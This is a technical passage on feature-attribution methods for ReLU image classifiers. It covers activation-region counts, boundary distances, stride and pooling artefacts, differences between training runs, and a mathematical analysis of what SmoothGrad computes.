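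The theorem requires the weights and constants to have continuous distributions, and the bound is useful only if B and C are moderate. For standard initial weights, C depends on the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers, so the result is independent of depth only for networks much wider than they are deep.

With more inputs, the total area of the boundaries is again proportional to the number of units. Hanin and Rolnick's paper on activation patterns also bounds the number of regions. For a network with N units and d inputs, the expected number per unit of volume is at most (TN)^d / d! if N is at least d, and 2^N otherwise, where T depends on the slopes and the distribution of the constants. The paper's title calls this "surprisingly few", but it is few only compared with the worst case for deep networks. A network with three layers of 64 units has 192 units, fewer than the 784 pixels of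 an MNIST image. The bound is then 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is the number of conceivable activation patterns, so it rules nothing out. A single hidden layer of 192 units would in general have that many regions.

The theorem shows that depth adds little to the average number of regions. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments even suggest that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones.

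Gradients therefore probably become less correlated as networks get deeper because each boundary crossing has a larger effect, not because deep networks have more boundaries. Suppose that two networks have 1,000 units each, half of them on, and that moving the input crosses 100 boundaries in each network, switching 50 units off and 50 others on. In a network with one hidden layer, 450 of the 500 active units stay on, and the path count from the previous section gives a correlation of 0.9 between the old and new gradients. In a network with ten layers of 100 units, with the switches spread evenly, 90% of the active units in each layer stay on, and the correlation is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35.

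### Counts in trained networks

Training could in principle push the number of regions towards the maximum by increasing the constants B and C. Hanin and Rolnick checked this with fully connected networks trained on MNIST, which reached test accuracies of 95–98%. They computed the regions exactly by adding units one at a time and finding which existing regions each unit cuts.

Before training, the number of regions along lines through the origin and a random training image was very close to the number of units, N. It fell slightly early in training, then rose, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). In planes through the origin and two training images, the count started near N²/2, as expected for a single layer of N units, and changed similarly during training.

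The initial count along lines is weak evidence about the space between two images, because a path from one digit to another takes a different route. Hanin and Rolnick drew the constants from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the constants were exactly zero, multiplying an image by any positive number would leave every unit's state unchanged. With constants this small, the line must cross nearly all its boundaries close to the origin, which is the image with every pixel at zero.

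Hanin and Rolnick also tried tasks where having many regions should help. They trained a network with three layers of 32 units on MNIST with some of the labels randomised, which the network had to memorise. The expected count along a line was 96, the number of units. More memorisation led to only slightly more regions. They also trained the same kind of network for 2,000 epochs to memorise arbitrary labels for random points in a plane. It started with about 4,600 regions, and after training it again had no more than a small multiple of that number, whatever the learning rate.

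These results make it implausible that ordinary training produces anything like the exponential sawtooth, at least in small fully connected networks. The theorem on activation regions does not cover networks with shared weights, including all convolutional networks. Hanin and Rolnick believed similar results hold for convolutional and residual networks, but had not verified the details.

### Distance to the nearest boundary

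For a given input, the distance to the nearest boundary has an exact formula:

distance = the smallest value of |zₖ| / ‖∇zₖ‖ over all hidden units.

Each unit's pre-activation is affine inside the region, so dividing its absolute value by the norm of its gradient with respect to the input gives the distance at which it would reach zero. The smallest of these distances across all units is the distance to the nearest edge of the region. If a unit has a large gradient, that edge can be close even when the unit's pre-activation is far from zero.

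Hanin and Rolnick proved that for random networks the average distance is at least a constant divided by N. They then measured it in MNIST networks at 10,000 random inputs, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance per pixel as the training images. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, rising quickly and then falling more slowly. They speculate that the network might first learn general patterns, which would enlarge the regions, and later memorise individual examples, which would shrink them.

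For 192 units, the range works out at 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to changing a single pixel by between half a grey level and two grey levels out of 255, which no person would see. These figures are averages. In the one network for which Hanin and Rolnick show the whole distribution, individual distances ranged over many orders of magnitude.

However, most changes to an image don't go in the direction of the nearest boundary. In direction v, unit k's boundary is at a distance of |zₖ| / |∇zₖ·v|, if moving that way brings the pre-activation towards zero. For a random direction in 784 dimensions, |∇zₖ·v| averages only about 3% of ‖∇zₖ‖, so the first boundary in that direction is typically tens of times further away than the nearest one in any direction. This matters when choosing how much noise to add in SmoothGrad.

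Region size may also depend on where the input lies. Novak and colleagues trained a network to 100% accuracy on the MNIST training set and measured how often its units switched along three closed paths: an ellipse through three training images of different digits, an ellipse through three images of the same digit, and a random ellipse far from real data. Units switched much less often near the training images than between them, and less often between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. Along the random ellipse, the rate was roughly uniform.

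The gradient was also smaller near the training images, but this is weaker evidence for attribution than the number of switches. Novak and colleagues differentiated the class probabilities, which the softmax flattens whenever the network is confident, while attribution maps usually start from the raw class scores. The number of switches does not depend on the softmax.

In a larger comparison on CIFAR-10, Novak and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether their labels were correct or random. They counted switches along a path of horizontally shifted copies of an image and found fewer in the networks trained on correct labels. So a network seems to learn a simpler function around the data when it learns real structure than when it memorizes labels.

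This partly conflicts with Hanin and Rolnick's finding that distances were similar for random inputs, training images and test images. The two studies measured in different directions, and a path towards other digits can cross no boundaries even when one lies very close in another direction. Novak and colleagues also trained until the network fitted every training image. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but neither study tested this. Both studies used only fully connected networks.

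### The case for an exact local model

There is a reasonable case for using the raw gradient. The network is affine inside each region, so the prediction f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ is exact for any change δ that stays within the region. Computing the gradient also requires no choice of neighbourhood and no random sampling.

One can specify exactly where the explanation applies by listing the half-spaces whose intersection is the region. The affine function and this list together describe the network completely on that region. Averaging over several regions instead can give coefficients that are correct in none of them.

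But an exact gradient may reveal little about the function if the region is small. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes/no questions and gives one fixed answer for each outcome, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. That gradient is accurate, but it doesn't show which features the tree uses. The zigzag's gradient is also accurate, but only within a strip 0.01 wide.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how much the gradient's wider usefulness depends on the function being close to linear. They consider attribution methods with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at a chosen baseline, a feature that never affects the output scores zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the models' scores. For a smooth function, the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the change from the baseline,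 plus a remainder. If small changes in the model also have a limited effect on the scores, the remainder is at most proportional to the function's largest curvature. For a linear function the remainder is zero, so all these methods give the gradient times the change from the baseline.

The zigzag has a large remainder. With the baseline at (0, 0), the three properties alone determine the scores at (0.3, 0.505), which are 0.3 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂. Each score is the amount by which that input has changed the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input instead gives 0.3 for x₁ and 1.01 for x₂.

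Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their result to ReLU networks by smoothing the network slightly and letting the smoothing shrink to zero. As it shrinks, the same jump in the gradient happens over a narrower band, so the curvature there rises and the bound on the remainder grows without limit. For a ReLU network with sizeable jumps, the theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the raw gradient to agree with other methods.

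### When a gradient is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn the complaint about tiny regions into a formal result. They represent the user's prior knowledge as a class of functions that the model might be. Learning the model's output at a point x₀ eliminates every function with a different output there, and the explanation may eliminate more. They call the explanation informative if it strictly lowers the Rademacher complexity of the remaining class. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can, on average, match random labels of +1 and −1 at randomly drawn points. If it does not fall, the remaining functions can vary as much elsewhere as they could before the explanation.

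If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient is highly informative, because it leaves only one function. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative at all. The proof is a simple piece of surgery:

- Take any function g that has the right output at x₀ and matches the random labels as well as possible.
- The randomly drawn points almost surely miss x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them.
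- Inside a ball of half that radius, replace g with the true model f, and join the two smoothly in between.

The new function has the correct gradient at x₀ and matches the labels exactly as well as g did. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out some functions, but it doesn't limit how the function can behave at the sampled points.

The result also holds for functions that stay within a distance ε of a linear function, however small ε is. Günther and colleagues describe these as linear functions with tiny, steep wiggles. The zigzag never differs from x₁ by more than 0.02, so it would be one of them if its corners were smooth. Even a user who knew that the model was almost linear would learn nothing about its overall trend from the gradient at one point.

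The gradient is informative only if both the steepness of the functions and the rate at which their gradients change are limited. The second limit requires ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ to be at most β‖x − y‖ for some fixed β. A ReLU network satisfies the first, because it has finitely many regions and hence a largest slope, but it violates the second at every boundary where the gradient jumps. Günther and colleagues do not treat ReLU networks as a separate class, but the same alteration can be made with piecewise linear functions. If the number of units is unlimited, a ReLU network can represent the altered function, so the gradient is again uninformative.

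The gradient of a piecewise linear function is informative if the user knows the pieces in advance, because the gradient and output at x₀ then determine the function on the whole piece that contains x₀. In a ReLU network, the pieces result from training, and the raw gradient does not reveal them.

An explanation can include the missing information alongside the gradient. Günther and colleagues prove that, for differentiable functions of limited steepness, a gradient becomes informative when it is accompanied by a radius within which it changes only slowly. For a ReLU network, the distance formula gives a radius within which the gradient does not change at all. Reporting that radius would let a reader determine how the network behaves everywhere within that distance of the input. Finding it requires the gradient of every hidden unit's pre-activation, which could take a lot of computation in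 a large network.

The gain would also be modest. An explanation counts as "informative" if it reduces complexity at all, and the proof holds for any positive probability that random points land in the ball. For inputs spread evenly over all possible 784-pixel images, the probability of landing in a ball of radius 0.005 is below 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁸. Real images are far less spread out, but the example shows that an explanation can be informative by this definition and still cover a negligible share of the inputs its user cares about. Günther and colleagues also expect many of their negative results to hold for gradients averaged over only a small neighbourhood.

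The raw gradient can still be useful despite the negative results. It correctly describes how the output responds to a minute change in the input, although the definition doesn't count this. More importantly, the results depend on the class of functions considered. A class that contains every differentiable function, or every ReLU network of any size, includes functions that no one would obtain by training on photographs. Hanin and Rolnick's counts suggest that trained networks are much less irregular than such a class allows. If the jumps in their gradients are also small, or mostly cancel over the distances that matter, a trained network could behave more like the curve g than like the zigzag, and its raw gradient would then be useful well beyond the region where it was computed.

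## Measurements on trained image classifiers and rival causes of the noise

Smilkov and colleagues made an early attempt to measure whether a trained classifier behaves more like the smooth curve or the zigzag. They added one sample of Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy version. The two images look identical to a person. Along this line, they measured the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. All three derivatives swung widely, although the network classified every image on the line correctly. The network was presumably Inception v3, which they used for their other experiments on photographs.

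"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" proposes that the scattered pixels in attribution maps come from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives. It presents this as a conjecture, asks for further evidence for or against it, and leaves open the possibility that the scattered pixels matter to the network. It also suggests that SmoothGrad's maps may look sharper because random noise affects some textures more than others. SmoothGrad had helped most with objects on a uniform background.

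### What the path plot can show

The plot shows that a trained classifier's gradient can change a lot between images that a person cannot tell apart. Smilkov and colleagues plotted each derivative as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient to check that the fluctuations were not negligible. But the curve also moves when only that largest entry changes.

Inception v3 takes 268,203 numbers as input (299 × 299 pixels in three colours), so changing each by only about 0.01 moves the image a total distance of about 5. That is hundreds of times the average distance to the nearest boundary in Hanin and Rolnick's small MNIST networks. So the path probably crosses a great many boundaries even in a random direction, and the plot shows their combined effect.

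A plot of one pixel in one photograph, along one direction, can't show how common such swings are. Like the shattering theorem, the plot compares gradients at different inputs, which does not by itself explain the speckle within one map.

To connect the swings with the speckle, one can split the gradient at an image into a stable part and a fluctuating part. The stable part is the average gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the image, and the fluctuating part is the remainder. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, its stable part is 1 and its fluctuating part is 2 or −2. The conjecture implies that most of the speckle is in the fluctuating part, and any speckle in the stable part needs a different explanation. SmoothGrad's cleaner maps fit the conjecture, but judging maps by eye doesn't measure either part, and an average over 50 copies still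 contains some fluctuation (about 2/√50, or 0.3, in this example).

### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues try to explain the noise by looking at which units are on for a single input. A pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if at least one path from it to the output has all its units on. If units switch on as readily for the background as for the object, background pixels get nonzero gradients even if they don't matter to the decision.

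To test this, they replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values and trained a convolutional network on the result. The patch carries no information about the class, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. Yet the gradient was clearly nonzero inside the patch. (They looked only at the inner 8 × 8 pixels, because the first layer's filters also mix the edge of the patch with the real image.)

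Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be "untruthful", but this depends on what the map is meant to describe. In the experiment that measured the amount of attribution, every image had the same patch, so training never taught the network to ignore changes to it. The network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so they respond in the corner as they do elsewhere. The gradient correctly shows that changing the patch would change the score. It is misleading only for someone who wants to know which pixels help the network tell the classes apart.

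In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues used masks to mark off the object in 100 correctly classified images, then blanked out intermediate activations belonging to either the object or the background. They measured the correct class's lead in score over its closest rival. Blanking out the object reduced this lead more than blanking out the background did. Yet when they inspected pictures of the network's feature maps, background features seemed to be active about as often as object features. They left a count of how often each kind is active to future work.

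Kim and colleagues also followed the gradient backwards through a larger network, Inception v4. Background gradients were fairly small in the upper layers but grew toward the input, and they attribute this growth to repeated multiplication. Their remedy, rectified gradient, passes the gradient back through a unit only if the unit's output times the gradient arriving at it exceeds a threshold. For comparisons on photographs they set the threshold at the 98th percentile, so only about 2% of the units in a layer pass any gradient back. The resulting maps are very clean, but this is weak evidence about the cause of the noise, because such a strict filter would remove most scatter whatever its cause.

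The patch gives better evidence. Rectified gradient and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, put little attribution there. All the other methods they compared, including SmoothGrad, put a non-trivial amount there. SmoothGrad should have removed most of the gradient in the patch if it consisted only of jumps that cancel between nearby inputs, so some of it is probably stable. However, they summed absolute values, so any fluctuation left after averaging a finite number of noisy copies would also add to the total.

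This hypothesis adds to the boundary account more than it competes with it. It concerns which units are on at one input, while the boundary account concerns how that set changes between inputs. A network could be exactly linear over a large region around an image and still respond to irrelevant pixels. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since every irrelevant unit that is on can switch off at a nearby input and add another jump in the gradient.

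### Strided convolution and pooling

Image classifiers shrink the image as it passes through their layers. A strided convolution does this by moving its filter two or more pixels at a time. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, and average pooling keeps the mean.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example of how stride affects the gradient. A 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across an image two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 at three of every four pixels and −1 at the fourth, in a regular pattern across the image. Because this layer is linear, it has no region boundaries and its gradient is the same at every input, so averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image would leave the pattern unchanged.

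Max pooling is different because it has region boundaries of its own. The gradient goes only to the largest value in each window, as in the earlier example of a network that outputs the larger of two inputs. This makes the map patchy, and the gradient jumps when another value becomes the largest. Max pooling therefore causes speckle through both its layout and its region boundaries. Averaging over noisy copies would at least spread the gradient among nearly tied values.

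Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the effect in classifiers for ImageNet photographs using a Fourier transform, which splits a map into patterns from coarse to fine. Gradient-based maps had more fine detail than maps from methods that only alter the image and observe the output. In a ResNet50, the share of fine detail jumped at each downsampling step as the gradient passed back to the input, and was fairly stable between steps. An untrained ResNet50 had a similar profile, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than anything the network learned.

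Muzellec and colleagues warn that their measure isn't comparable between stages with different image sizes, so the jumps are less conclusive than they look. They also compared networks at the same layer, which is more convincing. Replacing max pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling clearly reduced the fine detail, and results for VGG16 were similar. In VGG16, max pooling with a stride of 1 introduced less fine detail than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

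Fine detail in the gradient is not necessarily noise, however. Muzellec and colleagues argue that it is uninformative, because removing it hardly worsened the gradient's prediction of how the output responds to a small change in the image. Zero, shuffled and random gradients all predicted much worse. But if the change varies smoothly across the image, the fine detail cancels out of the prediction, so removing it can't make the prediction worse. Changing alternate pixels in opposite directions would be a stricter test.

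They also found that filtering out fine detail improved SmoothGrad maps. Their score measures how quickly the predicted probability rises when one adds pixels in order of attribution, minus how slowly it falls when one removes them. Filtering raised it from 0.18 to 0.28 for the raw gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. They chose the filter to maximise this score on other images, but the gain still suggests that averaging over noisy copies leaves some fine detail that filtering across pixels removes.

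Herdt and colleagues tried two ways to remove the stride pattern at its source. The first changed only the backward pass, shifting the gradient by one pixel in each direction and averaging the four versions. The second trained replacement layers without strided convolutions to imitate the original ones. The ResNet50 with these layers was almost as accurate as the original (76.05% compared with 76.15%), but its gradient maps had 8% less total variation, which measures how much neighbouring values differ. Changing only the backward pass reduced total variation by 13%.

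Even a perfect outline of an animal has some total variation, so these percentages are not the stride's share of the noise. Herdt and colleagues also computed their maps at hidden layers and left the first downsampling layer unchanged, so they did not measure how much that layer contributes to the noise in maps of the input pixels.

One result from Herdt and colleagues suggests that the pattern partly reflects how the original networks work. When they deleted pixels in order of attribution, using DeepLIFT at hidden layers, the new networks' predictions degraded more slowly than the originals', giving a deletion score about 12% worse. The researchers think the original networks may rely on fewer pixels, because a stride gives some pixels more influence than others. If so, a map without the pattern would look better but leave out something the network does.

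Transformers have a similar artefact. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) compare two ResNets with a vision transformer, which first cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The transformer's maps showed a grid of these squares even after averaging over 20 noisy copies. These maps describe how a training image influences a prediction rather than which pixels raise a class score, but for both kinds of map the gradient passes back through the same squares.

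### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can have quite different gradients if their random starting weights differ. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each image, they divided the size of the average gradient map by the size of the standard deviation across networks. This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the part that differed between networks was about 1.7 times as large as the part they shared.

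The same problem affected more elaborate methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the actual one, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late convolutional layer. The table gives the ratios on Imagenette.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
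| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients did not make the networks agree more on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 it helped slightly, most for ResNet101, where the ratio rose from 0.744 to 0.878. Small differences between these methods mean little, because Woerl and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on only 50 images and integrated gradients on a tenth of the validation set. Still, if most of the disagreement came from jumps that cancel over a short distance, SmoothGrad should have reduced it substantially. But Woerl and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad on the raw gradient, and integrated gradients may already have averaged away many of the jumps.

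The starting weights cause only part of the disagreement. When all the networks started from the same weights and only the random choices during training differed, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83. If the average map stayed the same size, about 70% of the variance remained. A fast training schedule does not explain the disagreement, since networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent had a ratio of 0.79.

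Woerl and colleagues then trained small networks with one to four convolutional layers on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The ratio fell with depth and rose with width, and it dropped markedly when they added ReLUs or max pooling to a linear network. This would fit the boundary account, but a nonlinear network can also reach different solutions in different training runs, and they could not distinguish this from the amplification of small numerical differences. Their VGG19 on Imagenette used softplus, a smooth replacement for ReLU, and its ratio was about the same as ResNet18's. The disagreement therefore doesn't seem to depend on the kinks in ReLUs, although VGG19's max pooling also has kinks.

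Whether variation between training runs counts as noise depends on what one wants to explain, so it is not really a rival cause. Woerl and colleagues had in mind a researcher who trains a classifier on, say, tissue samples to learn which features predict a disease. That researcher would treat anything that changes with the starting weights as noise, but someone explaining one particular network may need it to tell that network from the others. Woerl and colleagues think that the maps differ partly because the networks focus on different features of the same class. Averaging over 30 networks shows more clearly what they have in common, but the average may not describe any one of them.

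The variation between networks also includes some of the noise from region boundaries, because each network has its boundaries in different places. Averaging over networks would reduce that noise, so we can't tell from a cleaner average whether boundaries, learned features or something else caused the differences between networks.

### Separating the causes

An experiment could separate most of these causes by varying the input and the training run together. One would train about 30 networks, as Woerl and colleagues did, and compute each network's gradient at 50 noisy copies of the same photograph. One would then repeat this with the photograph shifted by a single pixel. The causes should behave differently:

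| Source of speckle | Between noisy copies | Between training runs | When the photograph shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region boundaries | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Response to irrelevant features | Mostly stable | Changes in part | Mostly moves with the photograph |
| Stride pattern | Mostly stable | Same spacing, different strength | Stays in place |
| Different learned features | Mostly stable | Changes | Mostly moves with the photograph |

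The separation would be imperfect because a smooth network's gradient also changes between noisy copies, so the first row would include ordinary curvature. Irrelevant and learned features behave alike in all three comparisons. Telling them apart would require something like the random patch, preferably with a different patch in every training image so that training encourages the network to ignore it. Repeating the experiment with average pooling would show how much of the fluctuation comes from max pooling and how much from ReLUs.

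Recent papers still cite activation-region boundaries as a cause of gradient noise without measuring how much of the noise the boundaries explain. Bacha and George give this explanation as their reason for using SmoothGrad and call the abrupt changes artefacts of a piecewise linear model. They also write that it is uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of what the network learned.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, produces cleaner gradient maps, but this could have more than one cause. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms earlier findings that the maps become sparser, and also reports that they change less when one adds Gaussian noise to the image. Kim and colleagues cite the cleaner maps in support of their hypothesis, since adversarially trained networks may have learned to drop irrelevant features. The greater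 stability would fit equally well with fewer or smaller jumps at region boundaries. Adversarial training may affect the stride pattern less. When Herdt and colleagues replaced the strided layers, total variation fell by 14% in an adversarially trained ResNet50, compared with 8% in the ordinary one, as one would expect if adversarial training had removed other noise and left the pattern in place.

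## What SmoothGrad computes

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and the resulting map estimates the gradient of a function smoother than the network.

### The procedure

To explain one class score f for an image x, Smilkov and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a noise scale σ and a number of samples n.
2. Draw n noise images. Each colour value of each pixel gets its own random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
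3. Add each noise image to x and compute the raw gradient of f at the result.
4. Average the n gradients, keeping their signs.

If ε₁, ε₂ and so on are the noise images, this gives

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of ∇f(x + εᵢ) over all n samples.

SmoothGrad averages the signed derivatives, and takes absolute values and caps extreme pixels only when drawing the map. Derivatives of 3 and −3 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 3, so taking absolute values before averaging would preserve the fluctuation that the method should remove.

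Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They drew maps for five photographs of gazelles at several noise levels, with 50 samples each, and found that 10–20% noise gave a good balance between sharpness and keeping the structure of the photograph. The best level varied between images. Beyond 50 samples, the maps showed little visible change. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad takes about fifty times as much computation as the raw gradient.

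The evaluation was also purely visual, because nobody knows what the correct map for a photograph is. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged that SmoothGrad highlighted the object more consistently than the raw gradient or integrated gradients. For photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted one class's map from the other's and looked at how well this separated the two. Both tests, like the choice of noise range, were based on how the maps look, not on how well they describe the network.

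### The smoothed network

Let ε be a random noise image and let E[…] stand for the average over all possible noise images. The smoothed network is

F(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

the average score of all noisy copies of x. Its gradient is the average gradient of those copies:

∇F(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

To see why, suppose one input feature increases by a small amount h. F then changes by the average of f(x + h + ε) − f(x + ε). We divide this by h and let h shrink. For almost every ε, the noisy copy x + ε is not on a region boundary, so the ratio for that ε approaches the ordinary derivative there. The ratios can't exceed the network's largest slope, so we can take the limit inside the average.

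The argument holds only if f is continuous. A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns zero for it, even though the smoothed tree has a nonzero slope.

There is a second formula for the same gradient:

∇F(x) = E[f(x + ε) ε] / σ².

The formula follows from writing F(x) as a weighted average of the outputs f(y) over all images y, with Gaussian weights centred on x. Changing x changes the weights but not the outputs f(y), so only the weights need differentiating. The weight at y = x + ε changes at a relative rate of ε/σ² as x changes. In this form, a pixel gets a positive score if the class score tends to be higher when the noise brightens that pixel. The formula uses only the network's outputs, so it also works for decision trees.

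Yu (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing*, treats the construction as a convolution, a weighted average over shifted inputs. One can differentiate a convolution by differentiating either of its two functions. Differentiating the network gives the first formula, and differentiating the bell curve gives the second.

A SmoothGrad map therefore describes F exactly, apart from sampling error, but F is not the network that classified the image. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) places SmoothGrad among methods that explain a smooth surrogate, a function that stands in for the original, whereas the raw gradient involves no surrogate. A single ReLU shows the difference. At x = 0, the function max(0, x) is 0, but its smoothed version is about 0.4σ. The smoothed version's slope is Φ(x/σ), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below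 a, so the slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping.

### How much the smoothing removes

Suppose the class score contains a wave, cos(w·x), where the vector w determines the wave's direction and how fast it oscillates. Noise shifts the phase of the wave by w·ε, which is normally distributed with standard deviation σ|w|. Averaging over the noise gives

E[cos(w·x + w·ε)] = exp(−σ²|w|²/2) cos(w·x).

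The wave keeps its shape and position but shrinks, and its gradient shrinks by the same factor. For a wave that repeats over a distance p, |w| is 2π/p:

| σ as a fraction of p | Share of the wave that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | less than 0.000001% |

SmoothGrad therefore nearly removes oscillations with periods of about 2σ or less and barely changes those with periods of 10σ or more.

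These oscillations occur in the score as the whole image changes, so the cut-off does not apply to fine detail across the pixels of a single map, such as the stride pattern.

The zigzag from the first section, f = x₁ + r(x₂), shows the cut-off at work. Its teeth repeat every 0.02. At the input (0.3, 0.505), in the middle of a rising slope, the raw gradient is (1, 2). Smoothing changes it as follows:

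| σ | x₁ gradient | x₂ gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 0.02 | 1 | below 0.0000001 |

At σ = 0.002, a noisy copy stays on the same slope unless the noise in x₂ exceeds 0.005, or 2.5 standard deviations. That happens in about 1.2% of cases, so the average x₂ gradient is 0.988 × 2 − 0.012 × 2 = 1.95. At σ = 0.01, the copies land on rising and falling slopes almost equally often, and the average falls to about 0.02. The smoothed x₂ gradient is largest in the middle of a slope, where this input lies, so it never exceeds about 0.02 for any input well inside the square.

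SmoothGrad ranks input x₂ above x₁ when σ is below about 0.0044 and reverses the ranking when σ is larger, so choosing σ means choosing the size of input change that matters.

### How fast the smoothed gradient can change

Smoothing also limits how much the gradient can differ between neighbouring images. If the network's slope never exceeds L in any direction, moving the image by a distance t changes the smoothed gradient by at most

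L × √(2/π) × t / σ, or about 0.8 × L × t / σ.

The proof applies the second formula to the network's slope instead of its output. When the image moves in direction u, the slope of F in direction v changes at the rate

E[(∇f(x + ε)·v) (ε·u)] / σ².

The first factor is at most L in size. The second is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, so its average size is σ√(2/π). Multiplying L by σ√(2/π) and dividing by σ² gives the bound.

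The function L × |x|, which a network with two ReLUs can compute, reaches this bound at x = 0. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) states a smaller bound of L × t / (2σ), which cannot be right because this function exceeds it. As the paper concludes, though, the map does become more stable as σ grows, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels. However, L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space and may be far larger than the gradient at a typical photograph, in which case the bound is too loose to guarantee much stability.

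The same expression gives the second derivatives of the smoothed network. The original ReLU network's second derivatives are zero at almost every input, because its gradient is constant within each region. In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues smooth a ReLU network with Gaussian noise and use the second derivatives of the result to measure how features interact.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. The bound contradicts this for an average over all noise, if "smooth" has its usual mathematical meaning. A series of higher derivatives at a single input also works poorly for ReLU networks, because those derivatives are all zero inside an activation region. The series therefore stops at the raw gradient and misses every jump beyond the region's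 edge.

### Sampling error and the change of function

A SmoothGrad map differs from the raw gradient ∇f for two reasons. The first is sampling error, because averaging gradients over n noisy copies only estimates ∇F. If a pixel's derivative has standard deviation s across noisy copies, the error in its average is typically s/√n. The second is that F is a different function from f. This difference depends on σ, and taking more samples doesn't remove it.

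In the zigzag at σ = 0.01, each sample of the x₂ gradient is either 2 or −2, so s is 2. With 50 samples, the typical error is 0.28, about fifteen times the true value of 0.018. Reducing the error to 0.018 would take about 12,000 samples. At σ = 0.002, the estimate converges to 1.95 as the number of samples grows. More samples will not move it to the raw gradient of 2, or to zero, which is the value someone interested in the overall trend would want.

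Comparing two runs with fresh noise shows only the sampling error, because the change of function is the same in both. Maps that stop changing visibly after 50 samples are also only weak evidence that this error is small. Quadrupling the samples to 200 just halves the error, and a viewer may not notice that in an image of many thousands of pixels.

A finite average isn't smooth either. If the same 50 noise images are used as x moves, the average jumps whenever one of the 50 noisy copies crosses a boundary where the gradient jumps. Each jump is a fiftieth of its original size, but jumps can occur in about fifty times as many places.

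### How far the noisy copies are from the image

Noise of 15% sounds like a small disturbance, but it affects every one of the 268,203 numbers in an Inception v3 input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical distance between the photograph and a noisy copy is

0.15 × √268,203 ≈ 78.

An entirely black image and an entirely white one are 518 apart. The noisy copies all lie at nearly the same distance from the photograph, within about 0.5 of the average, because so many independent random numbers contribute to each distance. SmoothGrad thus averages over a thin shell around the photograph and almost never samples anything close to it. Any two copies are about 110 apart, further from each other than from the photograph. The path along which Smilkov and colleagues saw single-pixel derivatives swing widely was about 5 long.

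SmoothGrad does not blur together everything within a distance of 78, because a noisy copy typically moves by only 0.15 in any one fixed direction, such as the direction towards another photograph. The damping formula depends on σ and the wave, not on the number of pixels. Brightening every pixel by one grey level out of 255 moves the image by about 2, many times σ, so a gradual response to such a change survives the smoothing.

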